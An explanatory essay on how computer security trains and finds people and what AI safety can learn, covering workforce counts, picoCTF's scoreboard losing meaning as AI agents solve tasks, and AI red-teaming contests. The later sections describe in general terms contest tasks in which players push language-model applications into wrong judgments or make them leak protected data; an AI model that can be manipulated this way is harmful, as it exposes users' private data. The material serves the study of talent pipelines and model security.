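# What AI safety can learn from how computer security trains and finds its people

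## What a training pipeline does, and the two workforces compared

Computer security is the work of protecting computers, networks and data from attackers. Since the 1990s, the profession has taken in many people who did not come through a degree and a graduate job. Some entered hacking contests as students. Others practiced on deliberately insecure software, reported flaws to companies for money, or studied and passed an exam for a certificate. Any of these routes let an unknown person show skill without a degree or someone to vouch for them.

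AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from AI systems. It includes alignment research, which tries to make those systems pursue the goals their developers intend, as well as evaluation and governance. The field is much younger and smaller than computer security. Newcomers often enter when a senior researcher reads their application, takes them on and later vouches for them, as happens in MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with mentors. Whether AI safety could build routes like security's depends largely on whether anyone can check a newcomer's work, which varies a good deal between kinds of safety work.

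### The four jobs of a pipeline

A training pipeline is the set of institutions that find people, let them practice, verify their skill and place them in jobs. An institution can do one of these things well and contribute nothing to the others. Finding people means reaching those employers would not otherwise meet. Practice requires tasks with feedback, and in security the tasks must also be legal, since breaking into a stranger's server is a crime. Verification gives employers evidence of skill that they will trust, and placement gets people hired, or at least paid for their work.

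Computer security has four well-known mechanisms for training and finding people. In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), solving a task reveals a secret string, the flag, which the player submits as proof. A deliberately vulnerable application is software built with known flaws so that people can legally find and fix them. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report valid flaws in a product. Certifications are exams in which candidates answer questions or, in practical exams, perform the job's tasks.

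| Mechanism | Finding people | Practice | Verifying skill | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | Strong where entry is open | Strong | Partial: a rank shows skill at contest tasks | Weak, unless sponsors recruit |
| Vulnerable application | Weak | Strong | Very weak: solutions circulate freely | None |
| Bug bounty | Strong: any outsider may report | Real products, little guidance | Strong: the company confirms each flaw | Partial: money and a track record |
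| Certification | Weak: candidates come forward and pay | Only as exam preparation | The main purpose | Strong where employers ask for the certificate |

Employers often do ask. The US Defense Department, for one, ties many of its cyber posts to approved qualifications.

People tend to combine the mechanisms. In *New to cybersecurity and need experience?*, Ramos and Prins (2025) advise students to build technique on the small challenges in contests, then hunt for bounties, which give them experience for a résumé and a portfolio of confirmed findings. They also report that 79% of security researchers who take part in bounty programs do so to learn. Prins co-founded HackerOne, a company that runs such programs and gains when more people join them. The article has no figures on how many students found work this way. Ramos and Prins also write that researchers acting in good faith lacked proper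 legal protection a decade ago, and that the spread of formal disclosure programs has since given students a way to test real systems without that legal risk.

### Checkable outcomes

A checkable outcome is a result that someone other than the person who produced it can quickly confirm as right or wrong. A captured flag is a very clear example. The contest server checks whether the submitted string matches the stored one, so the result doesn't depend on the checker's expertise or the player's name or school. A match proves that some person or AI system solved the task, but not that the person who submitted the flag did.

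Suppose a newcomer to AI safety writes a ten-page proposal for aligning a future model more capable than any that exists. Nobody can run the method on that model. Researchers can try it on a current one, but behavior may change as capability grows, or a model may behave well because it has recognized a test. Experts may disagree about the proposal, and it may take years to find out who is right, if anyone ever does. Until then, the newcomer's prospects depend on readers' opinions, and readers with little time will look at who wrote the proposal and who recommends it. Security's mechanisms let people avoid this dependence on patrons.

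Most work falls somewhere between these two cases. When a bounty hunter reports a flaw, an engineer at the company can check the report, but has to reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is, which takes skill and perhaps hours of work. The effort and time a check takes, and how far competent checkers agree, will matter more than any simple division of work into checkable and uncheckable.

### The work of AI safety, and how AI security differs

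Red teaming is the closest to hacking of the main kinds of AI safety work. Red teamers try to make a system fail, as an adversary would. They can see whether a prompt extracts forbidden instructions from a chatbot, although someone still has to judge whether the answer is really dangerous. Evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. Another team can rerun the test and compare scores, but people can still disagree about whether the test measures the danger it is meant to measure.

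Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings. Others can test a claim that some component causes a behavior by altering that component, but it is harder to confirm that an explanation hasn't left out anything important. In theoretical work, a proof can be checkable even if its assumptions fit no system that anyone will build. Governance covers laws, standards and company policies. Its results arrive late and have many causes, so even a successful policy is weak evidence of its drafter's skill.

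AI security is a separate field that protects AI systems, and the data and tools they use, from attackers. An attacker might copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or hide instructions in a web page for an AI agent to read. AI safety also has to deal with systems that do harm when nobody attacks them, because they pursue the wrong goal or because their developers misjudged what those systems could do. The two fields overlap, most obviously in red teaming, and an organization's name doesn't always show which one it works on. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had "Safety" in its name until 2025, works on both.

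The distinction matters for training because security's institutions are already moving into AI security. ISC2, the membership body behind the well-known CISSP certification, is preparing an AI security certificate. In October 2026 it also announced a coalition of employers, standard-setters and practitioners to work out what AI security jobs consist of. *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ISC2's chief executive, Scott Beale, said banks and hospitals still describe these jobs very differently, and that he hopes to have the first hiring toolkits ready by spring 2027. So even in AI security, where attackers and defenders are familiar figures, employers have not agreed on what a certificate should certify. Such a certificate also would not show that its holder can judge an alignment proposal.

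### Counting AI safety

The most detailed public count of the AI safety workforce is in McAleese's September 2025 post, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. McAleese estimated about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. (Two people working half time make one full-time equivalent.)

McAleese got these numbers by listing every organization known to work on the subject, some 70 technical and 49 non-technical, and estimating a headcount for each from its team page, LinkedIn, and its publications and their authors. McAleese called each final figure "an intuitive guess". McAleese also assigned each organization a single category, which allows a rough breakdown of the technical side. The entries add up to about 120 people in interpretability, about 100 in evaluation (at only three organizations),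 and perhaps a dozen in theory. The largest category, with about 190 people, is a miscellaneous one that includes both Google DeepMind's safety researchers and the staff of training programs, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

The total is probably too low. It leaves out people who work on safety only part of the time at organizations with other purposes, and McAleese acknowledged that AI companies may employ many of them. One reader noticed that the estimates for past years had all risen since the 2022 version of the post, and inferred that McAleese keeps discovering people who had already been working for years. On that reasoning, the true current number might be 50 to 100% higher, which would put technical AI safety at 900 to 1,200 people. McAleese thought part of the increase came from a change in the model. In the earlier version, each organization grew steadily from one person,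 while in the new one it has its present size in every year since its founding. This change inflates the estimates for past years but doesn't affect the current one, so the reader was probably right to adjust the count upward but adjusted it too much.

No full count for 2026 seems to exist. Extrapolating McAleese's growth rates, 21% a year for technical staff and roughly 30% for non-technical, would give a little under 1,400 people by September 2026. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarizes a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), gives a narrower count of roughly 373 people focused on making AI safe, out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

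The summary lists about 200 of these at OpenAI. McAleese had counted 25 there, including both technical and governance staff. Six months of hiring is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The two counts probably use different definitions of "safety", with one including people who make today's products safer to use and the other mainly those who publish safety research. Anyone who wants to train people for AI safety also has to define which work it includes.

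### Counting security, and what the "gap" means

The security workforce is thousands of times larger than the AI safety workforce. ISC2's latest figures, in *Employers Must Act* (2024), put the active security workforce at 5.5 million, almost unchanged from 2023. That is about 5,000 security workers for each full-time equivalent in McAleese's count, or 2,500 if the true AI safety figure is twice as high. The security figure is also uncertain, and BCG, a consultancy, counted 7.1 million workers. NCSES, a US government statistics office, traced such estimates in its *Cybersecurity Workforce Supply and Demand Report* (2024) to private and administrative data providers that use different methods and definitions of a security worker.

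ISC2 also reported a workforce "gap" of 4.8 million, and people who argue for new training routes quote it constantly. Ramos and Prins open their case for bug bounties with it. Readers could easily take the number for 4.8 million empty desks, but ISC2 stated plainly that the gap does not estimate job openings. It begins with a survey that asks security staff how many colleagues their organizations need. ISC2 (2024), in a note on method, sets out the calculation:

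gap = (workers organizations would like to have over the next 12 months − current workers) − (people entering the field − people leaving it)

Suppose that a country's organizations employ 100 security workers and want 150, while ten people are about to enter the field and five to leave it. The gap is the 50 additional workers wanted minus the net gain of five, or 45, even if the organizations have money for only eight new posts. The 2024 survey suggests that money is the obstacle. Respondents named lack of budget as the top reason for staff shortages, ahead of lack of talent, and 38% had seen hiring freezes.

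ISC2 extrapolated its global total from the United States to other countries. It left China and India out of the workforce figure because it lacked reliable data, but included them in the gap, where they account for about 3.1 million of the 4.8 million. Comparing the gap with the 5.5 million people in work therefore makes the shortage look much worse than it would if both figures covered the same countries. ISC2 has since stopped publishing the estimate. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) explains that respondents now rank missing skills above missing people.

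Job advertisements suggest weaker demand. *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026) reports a count by the staffing firm CyberSN of 235,786 security postings in the United States from January to September 2026. That is 26.4% below the same months of 2025, an unusually strong year, and about 4% below 2024. ISC2's gap for the United States alone was 504,307. Subtracting one figure from the other would be wrong because the gap describes a single point in time and postings accumulate over months, but many of those postings only replace people who left. Postings for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, fell by nearly half from 2025. Contests and bounties prepare people most directly for this job. Postings for AI security engineers more than tripled, but only to about 2,400.

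Security has become good at producing beginners who can prove their skills, but many of them now struggle to find jobs. In ISC2's 2024 survey, 31% of respondents had no entry-level colleagues on their teams, and hiring managers with open roles mostly wanted people with experience.

AI safety would reach that point much sooner. A security contest that finds a thousand able students adds little to a market with hundreds of thousands of job postings a year. A thousand newcomers to AI safety would nearly equal the field's whole workforce by McAleese's count, and the field could not hire them all at once. It would have to choose among them, so an AI safety contest would need to rank the strongest candidates well. A test that only separates the competent from the rest would be of little help.

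## picoCTF: hacking contests as training and talent search

For many years, security contests seemed to rank their best entrants well, which an AI safety contest would also need to do. Carnegie Mellon University's picoCTF is one of the most widely used of these contests. Its unusually good records of player performance suggest that it stopped ranking its top players well in 2026.

### From DEF CON to the classroom

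Capture the flag began in 1996 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. According to CTF Wiki, a reference site for players, the early contests had no clear rules or dedicated platform. Each team brought its own target, defended it and attacked everyone else's, and most of the organizers were volunteers. *The Order of the Overflow*, a proposal by Shoshitaishvili, Crowell and Doupe to run the DEF CON contest, credits DEF CON with introducing the board of separate tasks, the qualifying round and variable task values. It also describes how beginners could by then start with picoCTF, move on to CSAW, a student contest at New York University, and eventually try to qualify for DEF CON, where many of the players hack for a living.

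picoCTF, an entry-level hacking contest, began with a chance meeting in the summer of 2012, when researchers from the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, visited Carnegie Mellon and talked informally with the university's contest team, then one of the top two in the world. The team offered to build a contest for high schools, and the agency provided seed money. Chapman and Brumley (2013), in *picoCTF*, describe how 13 students spent four months turning 57 tasks into a web game about a crashed robot. The first of its four levels assumed no programming experience, and the last included tasks as hard as those in professional contests. Over ten days in spring 2013, 1,938 teams solved at least one task. The organizers estimated that 8,000 to 10,000 students took part.

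For the first five years, the picoCTF site closed when each contest ended. Teachers could not plan a course around tasks that would vanish, and players who wanted more practice had to wait a year. Carnegie Mellon then tried leaving the tasks up. The 2019 contest drew 39,349 participants, but by the time the university closed that edition in late 2020, 115,879 people had registered and teachers had set up 2,227 classrooms. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), who work at CyLab, the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs picoCTF, conclude that far more people wanted the tasks than wanted the contest. Since late 2020, CyLab has kept the whole library open all year and run the contest annually, and the platform now has more than a million registered users.

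### Separate puzzles and attack-defense

Most contests use the Jeopardy format, named after the American television quiz. Players choose from a board of separate tasks in categories such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). In one picoCTF task from 2013, players received a leaked password hash, a scrambled form of a password that can't be directly unscrambled. They had to write a program that added the system's extra characters, or salt, to each word in a dictionary and scrambled the result in the same way until one matched the hash. 1,279 teams solved it, but only 96 solved a much harder task, in which they had to make a flawed program run code that was already in its memory for another purpose. Chapman and Brumley note that even graduate students struggle with this technique.

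In an attack-defense contest, each team runs a set of flawed services and attacks the same services on other teams' machines. Players have to find the flaws and exploit them on those machines while repairing them on their own. They can't just switch off a vulnerable service, because the scoring rewards teams for keeping it running. Shapira (2026), in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*, describes one such contest in which a repair that stopped an attack but broke the service could lower a team's score. This is closer to what defenders do at work, where a company needs its website to be both safe and available. The format is also harder to run for large numbers of people, since every team needs its own machines and everybody has to play at once. A Jeopardy task can stay on a server for years and be used by any number of people, which makes the year-round version of picoCTF possible.

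### How a scoreboard separates players

The simplest scoring rule gives each task a fixed value. In 2013 the picoCTF organizers gave each task between 20 and 200 points based on how hard they expected it to be. They judged difficulty well, with a correlation of −0.8 between a task's value and the number of teams that solved it. Designers are not always so accurate, and teams get too many points for a task that is easier than the designers expected. Many contests therefore use dynamic scoring, in which a task loses value as more teams solve it.

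CTFd is a common platform for running contests, and its documentation, CTFd's *Dynamic Value*, gives this formula:

value = initial + ((minimum − initial) ÷ decay²) × solves²

"Decay" is the number of solves at which a task reaches its minimum value. The software rounds the result up and never lets it drop below the minimum. For a task that starts at 500 points, with a minimum of 100 and a decay of 50, the fraction is −400 ÷ 2,500, or −0.16. After 10 solves the task is worth 500 − 0.16 × 100 = 484 points. After 25 solves it is worth 400, after 40 it is worth 244, and from the fiftieth solve onward it stays at 100. The value falls slowly at first, so a task that few teams can solve keeps most of its points. Each reduction also applies to teams that solved the task earlier, so if fifty teams solve it, even the first ends up with 100 points.

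Under this rule, teams earn more points for tasks that few others solve. If two teams have solved the same easy tasks and one has also solved a task that only ten teams managed, that team leads by 484 points. But if fifty teams solve every task, they all have the same total, whatever the starting value, minimum or decay, and the organizers can rank them only by time.

picoCTF 2013 broke ties by the time of each team's last solve, but only three teams completed the hardest level that year, so teams could mostly be ranked by the tasks they solved. Shapira reports that 16 of 688 teams finished with the maximum score at BSidesSF 2026, a contest at a security conference in San Francisco. First place went to Veria Labs, whose software ran several AI models in parallel on each task and solved all 52.

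### Whether contests lead to careers

Many people who enter hacking contests later work in security. The evidence that the contests led them to those jobs is much weaker, because most of it comes from asking former contestants what they think.

*Self-efficacy in Cybersecurity Tasks and its Relationship with Cybersecurity Competition* (Wee, Bashir and Memon) surveyed 195 people who had competed at CSAW and found that 45% held security jobs. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the usefulness of the skills they had learned at 4.3 on average. They agreed less strongly, at 3.6, that contests had been a major factor in their career decisions. Finalists were more likely than others to credit the contest, but the correlation was only 0.20, so reaching the final accounts for about 4% of the variation in answers.

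The respondents had mostly entered to challenge themselves and sharpen their skills, and learning about careers came last among their reasons. Careers mattered more to first-time entrants than to those who had come three times or more, so Wee and colleagues suggest that recruiters concentrate on newcomers. They also warn that people with bad memories of the contest were less likely to answer. A larger problem is that the survey has no comparison group, so nobody knows how many equally able and interested students skipped CSAW and went into security anyway.

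There is good reason to think many would have, because contestants choose to enter and tend to be keen before they arrive. Bashir, Wee and colleagues (2017), in *Profiling cybersecurity competition participants*, surveyed 588 people from the same contest. Those who were confident in their abilities and liked investigative work were more likely to say they would pursue a security career. Wee and colleagues also review earlier research on the National Cyber League, a contest for US students, in which competing raised the interest of people who already had security skills.

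Even picoCTF, which its founders designed for complete beginners, drew many people with experience. In the 2013 survey, 61% of respondents said they had already programmed in an object-oriented language such as Java, and 30% reported some hacking experience. About 60% had heard of the contest from a teacher. The organizers found that emailing computer science teachers worked very well, while paid advertising and social media did little. Teachers can tell students about a contest they would never have looked for, so picoCTF probably found some people whom a contest aimed at enthusiasts would have missed. Chapman and Brumley did not track what those people did next.

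Alumni surveys should help with this, but the most recent one has a severe problem with its sample. *Confidence and Capability* (Zeichick, 2025) asked former players in the National Cyber League how it had affected them. The answers were very positive, averaging 4.66 out of 5 for its effect on their motivation to learn more about security. Zeichick, who is the league's commissioner, emailed 6,013 recent graduates and received 47 replies, a response rate of 0.8%. Another 34 replies came from a group of 62 whom Zeichick contacted because they already worked in security. The survey therefore describes a few people who liked the league enough to answer, and it selected over 40% of them because they already had the outcome in question, a job in security.

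Employers and governments clearly believe that contests help them find people. Symantec, Intel and Microsoft all sponsored the first picoCTF. In RUSI's *Cyber Exercises and Capture the Flag Competitions as UK Policy Tools* (2026), Katy Harrington, a fellow at the British defense think tank and a former contestant, describes how states use contests. Nearly 5,000 students registered for Italy's national program in 2024, and 942 reached the finals. In China, contests feed databases of people who may later join security companies or organizations with links to the state. Harrington says contests can help discover and develop talent, but warns that they are not complete training, since some formats reward speed over discipline.

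This evidence shows that employers value contest results, but not that the results have predictive validity, meaning that a score forecasts later performance on the job. None of these studies compares contestants' ranks with the quality of their work after hiring. Before 2026, the case for recruiting high scorers rested mainly on the common-sense assumption that someone who repeatedly solved hard security puzzles under time pressure, against strong opponents, probably knew a lot about security.

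### The Carnegie Mellon study

That inference requires the person to have solved the puzzles. Kearns and colleagues examined platform records from 2021 to 2026 to see whether scores still reflected what players could do. The study was observational and compared successive contests by score, by the time of each solve and by whether an account was new or returning. The 2026 contest alone had 14,286 participants and 116,127 solves.

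| Year | Hard tasks solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between ranks 1 and 50 | Leading teams that finished within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

In 2026 all of the top fifty teams solved every task, and only their finishing times separated them. One team finished in under eight hours. The gap in points within the top fifty had fallen from 5,150 to zero, but most of that fall happened between 2021 and 2022, before AI could have had much effect, and Kearns and colleagues caution that the 2022 contest used a larger set of tasks. The gap hardly moved from 2023 to 2025, so the change that needs explaining is the drop from 1,500 points to zero between 2025 and 2026.

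The median time from the opening to the first solve of a hard task also fell, from around 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. A handful of teams with good AI agents could have caused this drop by themselves, since the figure depends only on the quickest team for each task. But the change extended beyond the fastest teams. The share of the field that solved a typical hard task rose from between 5 and 7% in earlier years to more than 18%, and half of all US middle and high school teams solved at least one, up from about one in five the year before.

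CyLab keeps no record of whether a player used AI, so Kearns and colleagues had to argue by elimination. They considered three other explanations:

- **Easier tasks.** They say that the difficulty of the 2026 tasks was in line with earlier years, and that similar flaws had once taken players days.
- **Leaked flags.** Leaks in the past produced late bursts of solves among weaker teams. In 2026 the speed-up began the moment the contest opened, on new tasks, and was strongest at the top.
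- **Stronger entrants.** They argue that a more talented field would have improved across the board, whereas returning players improved less than before.

The first two replies are persuasive, although CyLab is judging the difficulty of its own tasks. The third is unpersuasive because the study measures returning players by percentile, their position relative to everyone else. An influx of talented newcomers would lower returning players' percentiles, which is the pattern that Kearns and colleagues offer as evidence against such an influx. Still, it is hard to see how a sudden influx of gifted teenagers could solve tasks in five minutes that had previously taken the best teams much longer.

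The timing also points to AI. In March 2025, Anthropic entered its Claude model in picoCTF, where it solved 32 of 41 tasks and came 297th out of 10,460 teams. A few weeks later, it solved nothing at PlaidCTF or in the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest contests. A model that could beat 97% of teams but couldn't solve the hardest tasks would have helped mid-ranked teams without eliminating the differences among the top teams, which fits the 2025 figures. Models improved a great deal over the following year.

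There is also direct evidence that players used AI agents. Some accounts submitted wrong flags faster than any person could type. Several participants wrote to the organizers to contest their disqualification, explaining that their agents had found fake flags on websites that claimed to list the answers and had submitted them without anyone checking them. A few asked CyLab to get the websites taken down.

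The most worrying finding is that players became less likely to improve in their second contest. Before AI tools were widely available, 84% of returning players improved their percentile, compared with only 41% of those whose second contest fell after 2023. Kearns and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI may raise their scores without building the skill that the scores used to represent.

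The comparison is weak evidence. The earlier group has 800 people and the later one 3,824, and the researchers themselves think the later group is broader and less specialized. They also acknowledge a ceiling effect. A player might beat 60% of the field one year, study hard and solve twice as many tasks the next. If newcomers with AI solve just as many, this player may now beat only 55% and will count as not having improved. Kearns and colleagues believe that a gap of 43 points is too large for this effect to explain entirely, but they don't estimate how much of it the effect could explain. The earlier group also comes entirely from players who moved from the 2021 contest to the 2022 one, which had the unusual set of tasks. In a shorter summary, Kearns and colleagues add that the gap remains after controlling for time on the platform, but this control addresses none of these problems.

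The records strongly support the claim that the picoCTF scoreboard no longer ranks the best players by skill, but only weakly support the claim that players have stopped learning. CyLab also has a stake in how people interpret the results, because it had already begun to turn picoCTF from a contest into a teaching platform, now called CyLab Security Academy. The study presents the results as vindicating that decision.

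### The argument that the open format is dead

Many experienced players had reached a harsher conclusion by the spring. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), a blog post from May, argues for it in detail. Its author began playing in 2021, won Australia's largest contest several times and later joined an international team that regularly finished in the top ten.

The post describes three stages. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, players could paste many medium-difficulty tasks into a chatbot and get the flag back, but this didn't work on hard tasks, and the time saved didn't decide contests. After Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025, teams could easily write a program that started a separate agent for every task. They could let the agents run for an hour and then look at whatever was left. By the time of GPT-5.5, models could solve some of the hardest available practice tasks from a single prompt,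 and success in an open online contest depended heavily on how many agents a team could afford to run. Harrington similarly writes that well-funded teams in international contests can buy more AI help, and that unequal access may distort the search for talent.

A high rank is now weak evidence of security knowledge, because AI agents can solve the challenges. The post's author argues that it is also weak evidence of skill in running agents, because most of the necessary software is free to download. A flag is as easy to check as before, but employers can no longer assume that the people on a team did the solving. Contests in attacking AI models, the closest thing AI safety has to a CTF, have the same problem.

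The post's most important point for training is that contests kept beginners motivated by showing their progress. A new player could watch their rank rise, join a better team and keep going, which made the hours of frustration bearable. When AI fills the upper part of the scoreboard, beginners see no reward for honest effort and feel pressure to use AI before they have developed their own instincts. This is the author's answer to people who say that beginners can still learn from the tasks, whatever happens at the top. The author advises beginners to use practice platforms instead, where nobody gains a rank by cheating.

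It is hard to test how many beginners react this way. Participation in picoCTF fell from 39,349 in 2019 to 14,286 in 2026, but AI may not be the cause, because since 2020 people have been able to use the tasks without entering the contest. The first-time players who entered in 2026 solved more hard tasks than any previous group. Some presumably found the contest more welcoming with an AI model to explain things, even if others learned nothing.

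The post argues that open online hacking contests roughly resemble chess with engines allowed during play, because organizers can't see what is running on a player's computer. Defenders of the format often compare AI models with chess engines, noting that chess has survived even though engines have been stronger than any human for years. But chess players use engines to train and to analyze games, and the rules forbid them during play. If every competitor could consult one at the board, few people would care who won. Tricks to confuse AI models work only briefly, and tasks designed to defeat them often become tedious guessing games for people too.

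The author also argues that elite finals can't save the format, because teams usually reach them through easier online qualifiers. If agents can win the qualifiers, some of the people who would have done best in the final never get there.

Much of this rests on one player's experience, and the absence of some famous teams is not enough evidence that the whole scene is emptying out. But the picoCTF and BSidesSF results support the post's central point that the open scoreboard no longer measures human skill.

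### Replies and repairs

Hack The Box, a company that sells hacking contests and practice labs, responded later the same month with *Human Competition (Capture The Flag) Isn’t Dead* (2026). The company accepts that AI can now solve many tasks and proposes that contests measure people and AI together. Organizers would record how a team reached the flag, how many wrong answers it submitted, what it spent on computing and where a person had to step in. Employers may well want this information, since their security staff will use AI at work.

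Hack The Box's evidence is less convincing than its proposal. Its main example is an April 2026 contest for the British financial sector, where the top two teams solved 74 of 76 tasks and the third solved 73. The company presents the unsolved tasks as proof that human judgment still counts. But only one task separated first place from third, so the scoreboard is close to the state that picoCTF reached. The winning team was two people with experience in machine learning and penetration testing, who ran several agents at once. Their expertise probably helped, but the result alone can't show how much. Hack The Box also reports that the number of corporate contests it ran grew 3.5-fold between 2023 and 2025. That growth came before the 2026 results, and those contests were for a company's own staff, whose names the employer already knows.

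Shapira, an active player, would split contests into two kinds. In one, teams would openly build AI systems and compete on how well those systems work. In the other, only people would compete, preferably in person, on machines and networks that the organizers control. Chess also separates human and computer play, and doing so here would make a player's rank reflect their own skill again. The rules would need care because players have always used software tools, and it isn't obvious whether automatic code completion should count as AI. The bigger drawback is that in-person contests would reach fewer people. A student in a small town could enter picoCTF from a school computer but may have no way to travel to a supervised event.

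Another popular suggestion is attack-defense, which researchers cited by Kearns and colleagues argue is harder to automate than fixed puzzles because it has live opponents and changing conditions. It may be harder, but the format offers no lasting protection against automation. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an attack-defense contest between seven computer systems with no human players. Shapira recommends the format for contests between AI systems. Attack-defense tests a wider range of skills than puzzles do, but organizers who want to know what a person can do will still have to watch that person play.

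Organizers could also ask players to explain their solutions in writing or aloud, as Kearns and colleagues propose. AI can easily write an explanation, so an oral one is a much stronger test. A player who can say why an attack worked, and what would have stopped it, has learned something even if an AI agent found the flag. Kearns and colleagues also propose tasks in which the first plausible answer is wrong and players must understand why to find the right one. They want more local contests, in classrooms and clubs, where people know each other and can agree on how to use AI.

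Oral explanation takes a lot of time, however. At 15 minutes for each of the 2,978 teams in picoCTF 2026, judges would have needed about 745 hours. Examining only the top fifty would take a manageable 12.5 hours, but those fifty would have to be chosen from the open scoreboard, which is no longer a good way to select them. Judges may also disagree about an answer, whereas automatic flag checking is consistent. AI safety would give up less than security by using oral explanations, because experts have to judge much of its work anyway.

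iCTF, which began in 2001 and was an attack-defense contest for much of its history, has already changed its rules. According to Shellphish's *The 2026 iCTF Competition*, it now uses separate tasks for high school and undergraduate teams. In some tasks, players must write and upload an AI agent, which then tries to solve the task without their help. Every team also needs an adviser who is a teacher or lecturer with a page on their institution's website, and the organizers check each adviser by hand. This requirement makes it much easier to know who is competing, but it also shuts out talented students who have no such adviser, and contests had been valuable partly because nobody needed one.

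## AI red-teaming contests: the HackerOne and Hack The Box event of 2025

Security companies have also applied the CTF format to AI. In September 2025, HackerOne and Hack The Box ran ai_gon3_rogu3, a ten-day online contest that copied the format closely. Players tried to make applications built on language models break their rules and earned a flag for each success, as in picoCTF.

### The tasks and how the organizers graded them

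Entry was free and everyone competed alone. Bozdemir and Bertollo's announcement, *LLMs adversarial testing with HackerOne*, invited both veterans and curious beginners, and pointed newcomers to a Hack The Box course. The only prizes were branded merchandise.

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) sorts the 11 tasks into two kinds. Two were output-manipulation tasks, in which players had to push a model into a wrong judgment, such as giving a support ticket a higher priority than it deserved. The other nine were data-extraction tasks, in which they had to obtain something the application was supposed to protect, such as an access code or paid content. In the last and hardest of these, the application held private performance reviews and used each person's role to decide who could read them. The weaknesses lay in the models' training and instructions, so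 players had no ordinary code to exploit.

A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so a designer's intended solution may fail on one attempt and work on the next. Players also find solutions that nobody planned. Some solved the final task without using a feature that stored reviews. The organizers accepted these solutions because they counted the task as solved if the application revealed protected data, regardless of the method.

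Grading outcomes lets organizers check results even when the target is unpredictable, but it rewards luck. A player whose message works once in twenty tries earns the same flag as one whose message works every time. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026) reran winning attacks from a later contest on the same models and found that many did not work reliably. Organizers who want to measure skill could ask players to repeat each attack several times.

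### A third of active players hit the ceiling

| Stage | Players | Share of registrants | Share of active players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 504 | 100% | – |
| Solved at least one task ("active") | 217 | 43% | 100% |
| Solved at least ten tasks | 124 | 25% | 57% |
| Solved the final task | 74 | 15% | 34% |
| Solved all 11 tasks | 72 | 14% | 33% |

It is hard to tell from the figures how difficult it was to get started. Bozdemir and colleagues report that 98% of active players solved the introductory task, but they count people as active only if they solved something, which excludes everyone who tried and failed. They also take the loss of 287 registrants, more than half the total, as a sign of a moderate entry barrier, but many of those people may have signed up for a free event and never opened a task.

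Like picoCTF in 2026, the contest could not rank its best players, because 72 of them solved every task. Another 52 players solved exactly ten tasks. An employer wanting to interview the ten strongest entrants would have had to choose from a third of the active players.

In *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, Bozdemir and Bertollo call the distribution of talent "bimodal", with roughly a third of players solving everything and many solving very little. They see a skills gap that training could help close. A simpler explanation is that the contest was too easy for its top third. The 93 players who solved fewer than ten tasks still averaged about five each, and harder tasks might have spread out the scores of the 72 who solved everything, too.

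AI assistance may have contributed, as it did in picoCTF the following spring. The rules in the announcement banned brute-force attacks and interference with other players but did not mention help from AI.

### DEF CON and Gray Swan

The HackerOne event was small compared with two other efforts. The first was the Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON in August 2023. The organizers' Business Wire release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, reports that 2,244 people tested models from eight developers. Each participant had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, and winners received a graphics card.

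This format reached many people, including 220 students whom one organizer flew in from 18 states, but it was a poor way to rank them. Anyone who tried every task had less than two and a half minutes for each. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) studied six cases of AI red teaming, including this event, and found that crowds with limited time tend to concentrate on the harms that are easiest to produce, so harder problems may go untested. At DEF CON's 2024 event, the organizers asked participants for major flaws in a model instead of one-off successes.

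The second effort is the Arena, a website run by Gray Swan, a security company founded by computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon. Gray Swan counted 631 participants in the Arena's first contest, in autumn 2024. The Arena held its largest contest with published results in spring 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) is the organizers' account of that contest.

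| Contest | Participants | Tasks and targets | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, August 2023 | 2,244 | 21 tasks, models from eight developers | Graphics card |
| Gray Swan, September–October 2024 | 631 | 25 models | $40,000 |
| Gray Swan and UK AI Security Institute, March–April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 44 scenarios, 22 models | $171,800 |
| HackerOne and Hack The Box, September 2025 | 504 registered, 217 active | 11 tasks | Merchandise |
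| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 464 | 41 scenarios, 13 models | $40,000 |

Sponsors have kept paying for these contests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists five more rounds of the late-2025 contest between January and August 2026. Gray Swan then relaunched the Arena in October with $300,000 in prizes, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

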